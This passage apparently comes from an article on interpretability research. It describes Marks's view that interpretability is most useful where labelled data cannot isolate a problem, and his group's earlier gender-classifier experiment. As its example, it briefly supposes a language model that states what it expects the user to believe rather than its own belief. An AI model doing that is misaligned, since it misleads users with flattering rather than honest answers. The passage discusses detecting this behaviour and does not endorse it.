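But Marks expects interpretability to matter most where nobody can collect data that isolates the problem. For example, a model might say what it believes, or what it expects the user to believe. If the two match in all the available data, researchers have no labelled examples that could train an ordinary probe to tell them apart. Marks and colleagues had earlier tried a simpler version of this problem, removing a classifier's reliance on gender without labelled data isolating gender. Deleting gendered words later worked well on the same task, which showed that the task was easier than they had thought. Marks still considers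 the general argument sound, but a convincing demonstration would need a task with no such shortcut.
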